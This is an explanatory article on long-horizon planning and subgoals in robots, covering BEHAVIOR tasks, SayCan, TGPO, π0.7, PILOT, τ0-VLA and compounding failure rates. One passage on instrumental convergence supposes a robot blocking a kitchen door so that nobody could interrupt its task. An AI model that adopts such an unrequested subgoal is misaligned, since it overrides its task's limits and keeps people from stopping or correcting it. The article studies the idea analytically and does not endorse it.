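# Long-horizon planning and subgoals in AI systems that act in the physical world

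## What do "long-horizon" and "subgoal" mean for a robot?

Long-horizon planning in robotics and artificial intelligence deals with tasks with many steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Robots are now fairly good at short movements such as picking up a cup or opening a drawer. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "refill the kettle" to show how much more a household job involves. The robot has to find a cup, grasp it, fill it at the tap, turn the tap off, go to the kettle, open the lid, pour, and close the lid. Each of these is a subgoal, an intermediate state or step that a system aims at because it serves a larger goal.

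Companies and research laboratories want robots that can finish a chore or a factory job unattended. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI also care about long-horizon planning, because many of their scenarios assume a system that receives one goal and works out a long chain of subgoals from it, including some that nobody asked for. Whether present machines can do anything like that with real objects has to be measured, and the measurements depend on what counts as "long".

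### Four measures of length

A task can be long in clock time, in the number of actions the robot takes, in the number of decisions that depend on one another, or in the time a person would need for the same job. These measures can differ greatly for a single task. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, defines 1,000 household activities for robots in simulated homes, and some of them are used in competitions. For the longest task of the 2026 competition, BEHAVIOR (2026) allows about 10.85 hours per attempt, based on one second of computing time for each of roughly 39,000 control steps. In the benchmark's first version, *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), the robot acted 30 times a second. If that rate still applies, 39,000 steps last only about 22 minutes inside the simulation. The step limit in BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules* is one and a half times the length of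 the average human demonstration, so at that rate a person steering the robot would take between 14 and 15 minutes.

None of this settles how much planning the chore takes. Imagine a robot arm that lifts parcels from a bin onto a conveyor belt, one every six seconds, for eight hours. It makes 4,800 lifts, but each starts from much the same situation, and a dropped parcel does nothing to the next one. In effect the arm repeats one decision all day. (The shift is still hard in its own way, since the machine must not jam or wear out.)

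BEHAVIOR's *Task 46*, by comparison, takes 4 minutes 16 seconds on average. The robot must take a tray with six slices of bacon out of the refrigerator, cook all six in a frying pan, and leave the refrigerator closed. It has to open the door before it can take out the tray, and take out the tray before it can cook the bacon. If the robot fumbles the door in the first ten seconds and never gets it open, nothing it does in the other four minutes can complete the task.

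The number of dependent decisions is therefore the measure closest to planning, but it has no natural unit, because "cook the bacon" can be one decision or fifteen, depending on how finely the task is divided. The time a person would need is easier to compare across tasks, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it for software agents. But a person would also need about eight hours for the parcels, so human time alone does not distinguish the two jobs.

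### Where subgoals come from

A person can write the subgoals down. The bacon instruction explicitly includes one, taking the tray out of the refrigerator, and BEHAVIOR's training recordings are already divided into subtasks, each with a description.

A system can also produce its own subgoals to carry out an instruction. In BEHAVIOR's *cook_hot_dogs-0*, the goal has two conditions: the first hot dog is cooked and the second hot dog is cooked. Both start in the refrigerator, and the kitchen has a microwave, but neither appliance is part of the goal. Someone or something has to work out the steps of opening the refrigerator, carrying the hot dogs to the microwave and switching it on.

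Finally, a system might adopt an unrequested subgoal, one that neither its instruction nor its training demonstrations contained. For example, a robot might block the kitchen door so that nobody could interrupt the cooking. According to the instrumental convergence argument, such subgoals will arise because some of them help with almost any goal. They can be hard to tell from derived subgoals, because both may help with the task. A useful test is whether the instruction implies the step. If the hot dogs are in a closed refrigerator, an instruction to cook them implies opening it.

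Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a robot has formed a subgoal that nobody requested. For example, the hot-dog goal does not require the refrigerator to be closed at the end. If a robot closes it anyway, that might look like initiative, but if the people who recorded the demonstrations closed the door out of habit, the robot is copying them. Identifying an unrequested subgoal therefore requires examining the training data as well as the robot.

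### One household task, worked through

BEHAVIOR's *Task 25* asks the robot to pack half a chicken and half an apple pie from plates on the breakfast table into two plastic containers from the countertop, put both containers in the refrigerator, and leave the refrigerator closed. It takes 7 minutes 16 seconds on average. The formal definition, BEHAVIOR's *clearing_food_from_table_into_fridge-0*, has a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. Written out in full, the goal comes to five conditions:

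- the pie is inside a container;
- the chicken is inside a container;
- container 1 is inside the refrigerator;
- container 2 is inside the refrigerator;
- the refrigerator is not open.

Each food can go in either container, so four final arrangements satisfy the goal. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan household tasks, calls such alternatives "goal options". Two of the four put the pie and the chicken in the same container, which is probably not what the person giving the instruction wants, so even a precise goal can differ slightly from the instruction it formalises.

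The five conditions describe an end state, and BEHAVIOR's task language defines no actions, so the steps have to come from elsewhere. One way to find them is to work backwards from the goal. A container can only enter the refrigerator if the door is open, so "door open" becomes a subgoal, even though the last condition of the goal requires the door to be closed.

| Subgoal | Among the five conditions? | Must come after |
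|---|---|---|
| A. Pie in container 1 | Yes | – |
| B. Chicken in container 2 | Yes | – |
| C. Refrigerator open | No | – |
| D. Container 1 in refrigerator | Yes | C (and, in practice, A) |
| E. Container 2 in refrigerator | Yes | C (and, in practice, B) |
| F. Refrigerator closed | Yes | D and E |

A, B and C can happen in any order. The "in practice" entries are less strict, since a robot could put an empty container on the shelf and fill it there, though awkwardly. The robot's body adds further constraints. A two-armed robot carrying a container in each hand has no free hand to open the door, so it must open the door beforehand or put a container down.

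Now take an incomplete attempt. The robot packs both foods, opens the refrigerator and puts container 1 inside. It sets container 2 on the floor, fails to pick it up again, and runs out of time with the door open. Full-task success is the share of attempts in which every condition holds, so this attempt counts as zero. BEHAVIOR's partial-credit measure, the Q-score, takes whichever goal option fits the final state best:

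Q = conditions met ÷ conditions in that goal option = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score because partial credit separates systems that would otherwise all score near zero. Its explanation of the score uses "sub-goals" more narrowly than usual, to mean the goal conditions. Opening the refrigerator earns nothing, and the robot loses a point until the door is shut again. By the published formula, a robot that never moved would score 0.2 if the refrigerator started closed. Ten attempts that each did everything except shut the door would average 0.8, with a full-task success rate of 0%.

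The conditions can also be too sensitive. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) reports that in the earlier version, opening a window slightly could change an activity from undone to done; the newer version added three-valued conditions to deal with this. A Q-score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a robot can finish anything. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), sensibly reports both measures.

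### Planners, policies and the loop between them

One common design divides the work between a high-level planner, which chooses the next step, and a low-level policy, which produces the movements. Liu and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, as the planner. They trained it to output a list of finished and remaining steps, together with a path drawn over the camera image. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Other designs use a single VLA for both planning and movement.

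The planner runs again after each short stretch of movement. If the gripper missed the cup, the new image shows the cup still on the table, and "grasp the cup" stays on the list. Acting briefly and then looking again is called closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the robot runs through a fixed sequence without looking. Real systems often mix the two. The BEHAVIOR rules let a policy return a batch of actions at once, which the robot executes before the policy receives another image, so a longer batch keeps the robot acting on an old image for longer.

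VLAs learn mostly from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task being performed, usually by a person steering the robot remotely. For the 2026 competition, BEHAVIOR offers 20,000 demonstrations totaling 1,950 hours. Operators made the 2025 recordings with two handheld controllers and a pair of toy robot arms, and quality control excluded failed grasps and accidental collisions. A policy trained only on such recordings therefore gets few if any examples of recovery, or noticing that a step has failed and restoring the conditions needed to continue.

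Some systems add a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often given a proposed action. A planner with a good world model could detect the problem of the two full hands before the robot reached the refrigerator.

### From Shakey to SayCan

The division between planning and movement dates back at least to Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in 1966. Shakey could take a command and break it into steps, whereas earlier robots needed an instruction for each step. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the same institute, developed STRIPS, a planning program that describes a state as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it adds or deletes. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) still teaches essentially this scheme, using the example of a smart home in which a door is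 closed when the fact "opened" is false.

The scheme produces subgoals almost mechanically. "Put container in refrigerator" has the preconditions "holding container" and "refrigerator open". If either is false, making it true becomes a subgoal, with preconditions of its own. The list of effects is, in a sense, a small handwritten world model.

Shakey's symbolic description of its surroundings had to be updated whenever the robot moved or something around it changed, and the robot was very slow. A symbolic plan can also be impossible for a particular robot arm to carry out. Task-and-motion planning addresses this by searching for a sequence of steps and checking that the robot can physically perform each one. If a milk bottle blocks the shelf, the planner can add a step to move the bottle. These methods classically need someone to specify the available actions and constraints in advance, and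 they often need exact knowledge of the scene. For instance, the ready-made actions that Srivastava and colleagues built for BEHAVIOR relied on object positions and shapes from the simulator.

Later work moved parts of this into learned models. In *Regression Planning Networks* (2019), Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues used a neural network to reason backwards from the goal "cabbage cooked" to a pot on the stove and a washed cabbage, until it reached a subgoal that a low-level controller could carry out.

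Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, then turned to a large language model for the household knowledge. Left to itself, such a model might answer a request for help with a spill by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. Their system, SayCan, therefore restricted the model to scoring a fixed list of skills that a one-armed mobile robot had already learned. For each skill it multiplied two probabilities:

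score = P(skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(skill will succeed, given the current scene)

The language model supplied the first factor. The second came from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate a skill's chance of success from the robot's current position. In an example with invented numbers, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3 after a spill. If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

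In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% and completed 60%. In the mock kitchen, it planned and completed every instruction that needed a single skill. For the fifteen long-horizon instructions there, it planned correctly for 73% and completed 47%. Most of the long-horizon failures happened because the language model stopped too early, for example after fetching one of two objects.

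The gap between planning and movement was even clearer in tasks with drawers. With only one arm, the robot had to take a bag of chips out, put it on the counter, close the drawer and pick the bag up again. Every plan for the 21 drawer requests was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests. SayCan also didn't check whether a skill had worked before adding it to its running list and moving on, so it could count a dropped can as delivered. Ahn and colleagues point to a follow-up system that fed success detection, scene descriptions and human comments back into the language model.

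## How do current systems form subgoals?

SayCan's language model could only choose from a fixed list of skills. Many newer systems generate their own subgoals, in several forms. In the food-packing task, for instance, the subgoal of opening the refrigerator could be a logical fact ("refrigerator open"), a stage number (3 of 6), a sentence ("open the fridge door") or a picture of the kitchen with the door open. Some systems also compare several candidate subgoals before acting on one.

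The form of a subgoal affects how a system can tell that it is complete. A program can check a logical fact exactly if something else has already worked out the state of the room, but when the subgoal is a sentence, the system has to judge whether a camera image matches it. The origin of the steps matters too, because a robot that goes through ten sensible steps may be following a list someone else wrote.

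### Facts that a solver can check

*TGPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write subgoals for a STRIPS-style symbolic planner. The language model receives an instruction and a scene graph, which is a text description of the home. The scene graph lists rooms, furniture and objects, what is in or on what, and states such as open, clean or filled. A separate file lists the robot's actions, with their preconditions and effects, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems.

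The model first writes a list of steps in ordinary language. It then translates each step into PDDL facts, such as tablecloth 20 being on dining table 18. For each fact, the planner searches for actions that make it true, and the software updates the scene graph as if the robot had carried them out. If a step involves facts A, B and C, the planner solves for A, then for A and B together, then for all three, so the result can't satisfy C at the expense of A. The model can therefore leave many of the actions out of its list. In the hot-dog task, it could write "hot dog in microwave" and the planner would find the actions needed to open the doors.

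The planner can confirm that a plan is feasible, but not that it is what the person wanted. For the request "Create a classy dinner atmosphere and tidy afterward", the paper lists a sixteen-step plan. In the first twelve steps, the robot lifts six objects off the dining table, one at a time, and puts each back on the same table. The plan may well be feasible, but none of its steps tidies anything up afterwards.

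The training reward therefore multiplies two scores:

reward = feasibility (0 or 1) × task completion (between 0 and 1)

The planner supplies the feasibility score, and a large language model evaluates completion. If any subgoal is unsolvable, the whole plan receives a reward of zero.

A general-purpose language model wrote the initial training examples, and the researchers kept those that passed both checks. During reinforcement learning, a larger language model rewrote lists of steps that had scored badly, and the smaller model practised turning the corrected lists into subgoals. The larger model's help made almost no difference on long tasks with explicit instructions, where TGPO scored 77.3% and the best method without that help scored 77.1%. On abstract requests such as "Clean up the house for a festival gathering", TGPO scored 70.2% and the other method 54.0%. So the larger model seems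 to have helped mainly with working out what people want.

To measure what the subgoals add, the researchers used the same data and settings to train another version of the model that outputs the whole action sequence directly.

| Test tasks | Subgoals plus planner | Direct action sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy household requests | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| Complex, explicit requests | 77.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstract requests | 70.2% | 44.1% |
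| Requests written by people | 73.6% | 54.1% |
| 50 BEHAVIOR tasks | 70.3% | 54.4% |

The direct version often failed by breaking a constraint such as a precondition, an error the planner rules out by design. On plans of more than 30 actions, its score dropped by 43%, compared with 16% for the version with subgoals.

These scores are for plans that no robot carried out. They include partial credit, and two language models graded the plans for the household requests. The comparison is still informative because the same graders scored both versions. A more serious limitation is that TGPO assumes a complete and correct scene graph. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen would have to build one from its cameras, and it couldn't list the contents of a refrigerator it hadn't opened.

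### Stages of a known task

A robot that performs only a fixed set of tasks doesn't need to write subgoals. Its designers can divide each task into numbered stages and train a network to estimate the current stage, which the policy receives as an extra input. This helps because a single camera image can be ambiguous. In the food-packing task, the refrigerator is closed at both the start and the end, so a close view of the door doesn't show whether the robot should open it or stop.

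The simplest way to define stages is to cut every demonstration into equal slices of time, which needs no labelling. But people work at different speeds, so the same stage can start at different points in the task. Suppose the designers cut two equally long recordings of the food-packing task into eight stages of about 55 seconds each. If one operator opens the refrigerator after 100 seconds and the other after 120, the door would be open in one recording and closed in the other when stage 3 starts, at about 110 seconds.

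Semantic stages avoid this by putting the boundary at an event, so that one stage always begins when the door opens, for example. Someone has to label the event in the recordings, or software has to detect it, but each stage then has a definite end that the system can check for.

Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak won the 2025 BEHAVIOR competition with a policy that takes stage signals as an input. Liu, Li and colleagues used this policy to carry out TGPO's plans in the BEHAVIOR simulator, with the stage signals following the plan. On ten new tasks that they made by recombining skills from existing tasks, the policy achieved 23% task completion alone and 36% with TGPO, although 90% of the plans had passed the feasibility check.

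The paper attributes the lower figure to the policy's reliance on the order of actions in its demonstrations. That can only be part of the explanation, because completion on the original tasks was just 26%. Besides the subgoals, the combined system had a conventional route-finding program to drive the robot between places, and it used the simulator's internal data to tell when each action had finished. The 13-point gain may therefore overstate what the subgoals contributed.

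### Subtasks in words

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, gives its VLAs subtasks as sentences. Its 2025 model, π0.5, received a short description of the next step along with the overall task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor whose prompts include both and add more detail. If the overall task is "clean the kitchen", for example, the subtask might be "open the fridge door".

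A separate high-level policy writes each subtask based on the robot's observations, the overall task and the list of earlier subtasks. The vision-language-action model (VLA) then produces movements in short batches. On robots that run at 50 steps a second, it executes 15 or 25 steps of each batch (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before switching to a new one.

The high-level policy determines from the scene whether a subtask is complete, then moves on by outputting a different one. If it mistakes a closed refrigerator for an open one, it instructs the VLA to take out food while the door is still closed. The policy learned where one step ends and the next begins from recordings that the company had segmented and labeled with descriptions.

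Because the VLA responds to sentences regardless of who writes them, a person can do the high-level policy's job. Physical Intelligence calls this coaching, and tried it on three kitchen tasks for which it had deliberately collected no robot data: putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, emptying an air fryer, and toasting a bagel. These tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes. In the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot first received only the command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts, it did part of the task but didn't finish. The paper goes further and states that a command alone would not work for an unseen long-horizon task of this kind.

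The robot did much better when a person gave it one command at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer". π0.5 and its successor π0.6 did very poorly with the same coaching because they couldn't follow the commands well enough. The robot's model is therefore better than those two at carrying out an unfamiliar subtask, which is an advance even though a person did the planning.

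After several coaching sessions, the company fine-tuned the high-level policy on the recorded commands, so nobody had to steer the arms to produce new demonstrations. The robot could then do the task on its own, and across five tasks it performed about as well as it had with live coaching.

This experiment separates planning from movement quite cleanly. π0.7 could already produce most of the movements, but it lacked a list of steps in words that it could act on. A person supplied the list, and fine-tuning let the robot repeat it. The final autonomous run is therefore good evidence that π0.7 can learn a procedure from speech, and weak evidence that it can work out how to use a new appliance. (A general-purpose language model could also supply the list, as it does in agents that call robot skills as tools.)

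The model's training data also included some examples of air fryers. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closed one, as well as related data in a public dataset. Similar appliances appeared in videos of people too. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish which tasks are unseen because the dataset is so large. They put success at 60–80% for tasks, or pairings of task and robot, that they regard as unseen, while success on familiar tasks often exceeds 90%.

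### Images of what should happen next

π0.7 can also receive subgoal images, because a sentence such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle. A world model takes the current camera views and the subtask, and generates an image of what each camera should see once the subtask is complete. It makes new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Each set takes about 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

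The subgoal images helped most when an instruction contradicted the training data. The company had recorded robots moving food from a refrigerator to a microwave, but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the images were critical to success. The images also helped π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

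In π0.7 the images show how to carry out a subtask that the high-level policy or a coach has already chosen. In Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026), *PILOT*, the images themselves divide up the task. PILOT receives a camera image and an instruction, and a video model generates a short film of the task going well. Six evenly spaced frames from the film become the subgoals. PILOT then looks for movements that bring the scene close to the current frame, using this cost:

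cost = ‖predicted state − subgoal state‖²

Both states are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. A world model supplies the predicted state for each candidate sequence of movements. The search starts from a sequence suggested by a VLA, tries many variations, keeps those that score best, and generates new variations of them. The real robot plans two steps ahead, executes one step, and plans again.

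With such a short planning horizon, a picture of the finished task isn't enough. To put a cup in a bowl, the gripper must first move to the cup, which can make the scene look less like the final picture. A planner that predicts only two steps ahead rejects this move because the improvement comes later, so it stops where the scene resembles the goal even though the cup hasn't moved. A nearby subgoal image makes moving to the cup count as progress.

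The real-robot test had four tasks, with 20 attempts at each. In every task, the robot had to pick up one object and place it in a container. Planning towards a photograph of the finished task never succeeded. The VLA alone succeeded in 13.8% of attempts, planning with generated subgoals in 55.0%, and the full system in 68.8%. Because the planner looked equally far ahead with and without subgoals, this is one of the cleaner demonstrations that subgoals matter. But the tasks are long only for a planner that looks two steps ahead, and they are much shorter than packing food into a refrigerator.

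The researchers varied the length in Push-T, a simulated test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Each figure below comes from 30 starting positions.

| What guides the planner | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final picture only | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Final picture and VLA suggestions | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated subgoals and VLA suggestions | 80.0% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
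| Frames from an expert's recording and VLA suggestions | 90.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The VLA's suggestions could not replace subgoals on the longer tasks. The system lost 30 percentage points on medium and long tasks by having to imagine its subgoals, as the last two rows show. The generated frames might be badly timed or show states that the robot can't reach.

Subgoals were less useful on their own in LIBERO-10, a simulated set of ten two-stage tabletop tasks. Planning with generated subgoals but without the VLA's suggestions succeeded in 22% of attempts, apparently because the subgoals didn't make up for a poor search over movements. The VLA alone succeeded in 38%, and the two together succeeded in 60%.

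PILOT does not check whether it has reached a subgoal. It allows two rounds of planning and movement for each subgoal image and then moves on to the next. If the gripper misses the cup, the target soon becomes an image of the cup in the air, while the real cup is still on the table. Liu, Cui and Desingh acknowledge that this fixed schedule can hinder recovery after a failed grasp.

### Comparing subtasks before acting

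PILOT compares possible movements towards a subgoal that it has already accepted. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, apply a similar idea one level up, to the choice of the subgoal itself. Their reason is that a robot can carry out the wrong subtask perfectly, and by the time it notices, it has already changed the room. The system, from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and its research partners, works as follows:

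1. A proposal model reads the camera images, the instruction, the previous subtask and a memory of progress so far. It updates the memory and proposes the next subtask.
2. If the model's confidence in its own wording is high enough, the system uses the proposal immediately.
3. Otherwise the proposal model generates several candidates, and a world model draws what the robot's head camera would see after each one.
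4. A value model rates each imagined result on a five-level scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly correct". The system keeps the best candidates and can repeat the process from their imagined images to look further ahead.
5. Another model reads the surviving sequences and writes the subtask for the VLA. It can write one that appears in none of them.

With three candidates at a time, two kept for the next round, and two rounds in total, the system would predict 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 results before choosing a subtask.

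As in π0.7, a subtask ends when the high-level model writes a different one. The memory makes this decision easier but can be wrong. To teach the proposal model to correct such errors from the images, Cai and colleagues trained it on deliberately corrupted memories, including some that lagged behind the robot's real progress and some that ran ahead of it.

The experiments test subtasks and search separately. The numbers below are successes out of ten attempts on real robots. A dash marks a combination missing from the published comparison.

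| Task | Typical length | Whole instruction given to VLA | Subtasks, no search | Subtasks with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 25 steps, 8 min | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Prepare ingredients | 14 steps, 4 min | 2 | 4 | – |
| Tomato and egg stir-fry | 22 steps, 10 min | 0 | 4 | – |
| Make milk tea | 13 steps, 3 min | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Order books by height | 3 steps, 1 min | – | 6 | 9 |

Over the first four tasks, supplying subtasks raised full-task success from 27.5% to 45%. More than half of that gain came from the stir-fry, where the deciding step was adding salt. Salt hardly changes how the dish looks, so policies that worked directly from the whole instruction tended to add it again or skip it. The hierarchical system kept a record that it had added the salt, so the improvement probably came at least as much from memory as from subgoals.

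With ten attempts per task, a difference of two successes could easily be chance, but search helped on all three tasks where the researchers tried it. The gain was largest on the task where the robot has to arrange four books from tallest to shortest by swapping any two at a time. Which of the six possible swaps is right depends on the current order, so a memorised sequence of swaps is of little use.

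The researchers also tested the high-level model by itself on starting arrangements that were not in its training data. It chose the correct next swap 50.0% of the time with a single proposal. Generating several proposals and taking the one with the best predicted result raised this to 57.5%, and the full search reached 74.0%. Accuracy rose quickly at first as computation increased, then levelled off.

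### Whose decomposition is it?

All of these systems produce some subgoals while the robot is running, but people or other models had usually supplied a great deal beforehand.

| System | Source of the steps it learned from | What it works out during a task |
|---|---|---|
| TGPO | Lists by a general-purpose language model, with corrections by a larger one | A new list for each request; the planner fills in the actions |
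| Stage-based policy | Stages that designers cut from demonstrations | Which stage the robot has reached |
| π0.7 | Descriptions of recorded segments, or a coach's commands | Which instruction comes next, and what the result should look like |
| PILOT | Ten demonstrations per real-robot task, plus the video model's earlier training | A series of images for the current scene |
| τ0-VLA | Existing subtask annotations and demonstrations | Which subtask to choose, after comparing alternatives when unsure |

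The stage-based policy is the least able to form new subgoals. It has no stage for unlocking a refrigerator if no demonstration contained a lock. TGPO is the most able, since it writes new lists of subgoals for requests it has never seen, and it scored 73.6% on short requests written by people. But it can only name facts and objects that its PDDL file and scene graph provide. If the file contains no action for unlocking, the planner can't add one.

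τ0-VLA writes its subtasks in free text, so it has no such formal limit. Its training introduces a softer one. The value model learned to grade each candidate by comparing it with the next step in the annotated demonstration. A workable step that the annotators didn't use could therefore get a low score, and the search would then steer the robot back towards the human's route. The result with unfamiliar book arrangements shows that the system can choose correctly in situations it hasn't seen. However, the goal and the available swaps were the same as in training.

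Ai and colleagues defend π0.7 against a similar worry. They suggest that recombining familiar skills is the essence of this kind of generalisation, and that whether a behaviour is truly new makes little practical difference to a user. This is reasonable from the user's perspective, but the difference matters a lot when predicting how the robot would handle a task that nobody has broken down for it. For that prediction, the uncoached air-fryer attempt is the more relevant evidence.

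Supplying a decomposition is nevertheless becoming less work. To teach a conventional VLA the air-fryer task, someone would have had to steer the robot's arms through it many times. With π0.7, a person talked the robot through the task in several sessions, after which it could repeat the steps alone. A robot of this kind could learn many long chores in a home or workplace while remaining poor at working out the steps of a new one.

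## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A robot that has the right list of steps still has to get through all of them, and it can fail at each one. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. A task with n steps then succeeds with probability

P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

At 95% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

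| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The last column matches a published dishwasher demonstration with 61 actions. Rearranging the formula gives the per-step reliability needed to reach a target success rate, p = P^(1/n). To finish 61 steps nine times out of ten, a robot needs 0.9^(1/61) ≈ 99.83% reliability per step, or about one failure in 580 steps. Reliability this high is hard even to measure. A robot with 99% reliability per step would finish only about half of its 61-step tasks, but it would still have a 37% chance of passing 100 single-step trials without a failure.

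Retrying failed steps can greatly improve success on long tasks. If the robot can try each failed step once more, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. Success per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and success over twenty steps rises from 36% to 95%. To meet the 61-step target, each attempt would need to succeed only about 95.8% of the time.

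This calculation holds only if the robot notices the failure, the failure leaves the scene intact, and the second attempt does not repeat the mistake.

### A measured chain

The exact formula for a chain uses conditional probabilities:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × …

The simple model uses the same p for every factor. One way to test this assumption is with CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and some blocks. A robot arm receives one instruction after another, and nobody resets the scene in between. The standard chain has five tasks, and *Long-VLA* (2025) introduced a ten-task version called L-CALVIN.

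*VAMPO* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts the next few moments of video and turns the prediction into movements. The system completed the first task in 97% of the ten-task chains and all ten tasks in 39%. Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Long-horizon Robot Manipulation on CALVIN ABC→D long-horizon*, lists the rates in between. The last column below divides each rate by the one before it, which gives the success rate on each task among chains that reached it.

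| Tasks completed in a row | Measured | Predicted by 0.97ⁿ | Success on the latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 81% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 | 75% | 89% | 93% |
| 5 | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| 6 | 64% | 83% | 90% |
| 7 | 61% | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 51% | 78% | 84% |
| 9 | 45% | 76% | 88% |
| 10 | 39% | 74% | 87% |

If every task independently succeeded 97% of the time, as the first does, 74% of ten-task chains would finish, almost twice the measured rate. A constant 91% per task would match the measured rate, but testing only the first task would not reveal that figure, because the first task starts from a prepared scene, while every later one starts wherever the arm and the objects ended up. Other systems on the leaderboard also finish fewer chains than their first-task success rates predict. π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeds on the first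 task 84% of the time, which predicts that 17% of chains would finish all ten tasks, but 11% do.

Some of the decline may come from harder tasks later in the chain. The success rate of Ge and colleagues' system falls from 98.0% to 83.1% over the standard five-task chains, but it is 71% after five tasks in the ten-task version. The mix of tasks therefore seems to matter as well as their position in the chain.

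Success can also fall more slowly than it would if steps were independent. If every step is certain to succeed in half of all kitchens and has a 90% chance in the other half, the average is still 95% per step, but twenty-step tasks succeed 56% of the time instead of 36%. Attempts in the harder kitchens tend to fail early, so more of the remaining attempts are in the easier ones and the success rate per step rises. In the CALVIN chain this rate falls, so whatever makes the later tasks harder outweighs any such effect.

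Ge and colleagues attribute part of the decline to small errors in the predicted video. These errors can change when the gripper closes, so the next prediction may start from a worse scene. Other causes require different remedies.

### Scenes that look alike

A policy that receives only the current image can't always identify which stage of the task it has reached, even if it grasps and places objects well. The closed refrigerator in the food-packing task is one example.

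In *LongBench*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this difficulty from ordinary clumsiness. They set ten tasks for a real tabletop arm and collected 100 demonstrations of each. In five tasks, the current image and instruction are enough to determine the next action. In the other five, the robot also needs to know what happened earlier. When it wipes a plate, for instance, the image doesn't show how many wipes it has done.

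The researchers trained six policies on these demonstrations and gave each policy ten attempts per task. The scores below are the average percentage of stages completed, so they include partial progress that a full-task success rate would leave out.

| Policy | Uses past images | Next step visible | Next step depends on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 86.3 | 37.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | No | 51.2 | 21.2 |
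| MemoryVLA | Yes | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| SmolVLA | No | 46.6 | 42.6 |
| CronusVLA | Yes | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 32.7 | 16.6 |

When the next step was visible, scores depended more on how robustly a policy carried out its movements. On these tasks, π0, which has no memory, scored far higher than both policies with memory. Its score was 49 points lower on the tasks that depend on history.

A task's duration was a poor guide to its difficulty. Among the five tasks without hidden information, opening drawers took longest, at about 48 seconds, and π0 scored 95.0 on it. The shortest, at about 24 seconds, was a grasping task in which the robot had to act within a brief window. π0 scored 73.3 on it, and no other policy scored above 13.3.

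Memory helped on some tasks. MemoryVLA scored highest of the six policies at wiping the plate (82.5) and swapping blocks (36.0). But on a block-hiding task, SmolVLA scored 55.0 without using past images, while MemoryVLA scored 24.0 and CronusVLA 20.0. The policies with memory often failed early in that task, before they had stored much information. Chen and colleagues suggest that these policies may have kept the wrong cues or committed too early to a wrong interpretation of the situation.

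Their results show no consistent gain from memory, but they can't isolate its effect because the six policies also differ in architecture and earlier training. The researchers call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. A cleaner test would add memory to one model and change nothing else.

### What a robot needs to remember

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) did roughly that with Physical Intelligence's π0.6. A robot that cooks for fifteen minutes can't feed every camera image from that time into its model and still react quickly, so MEM splits the robot's memory into two parts.

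For the short-term part, the low-level policy receives recent video frames as well as the current one. A video encoder compresses them so that the rest of the model processes no more image data than before. The frames covered about five seconds in the first phase of training and later up to 54 seconds. They let the robot remember an object hidden by its own arm, or see that its last grasp missed.

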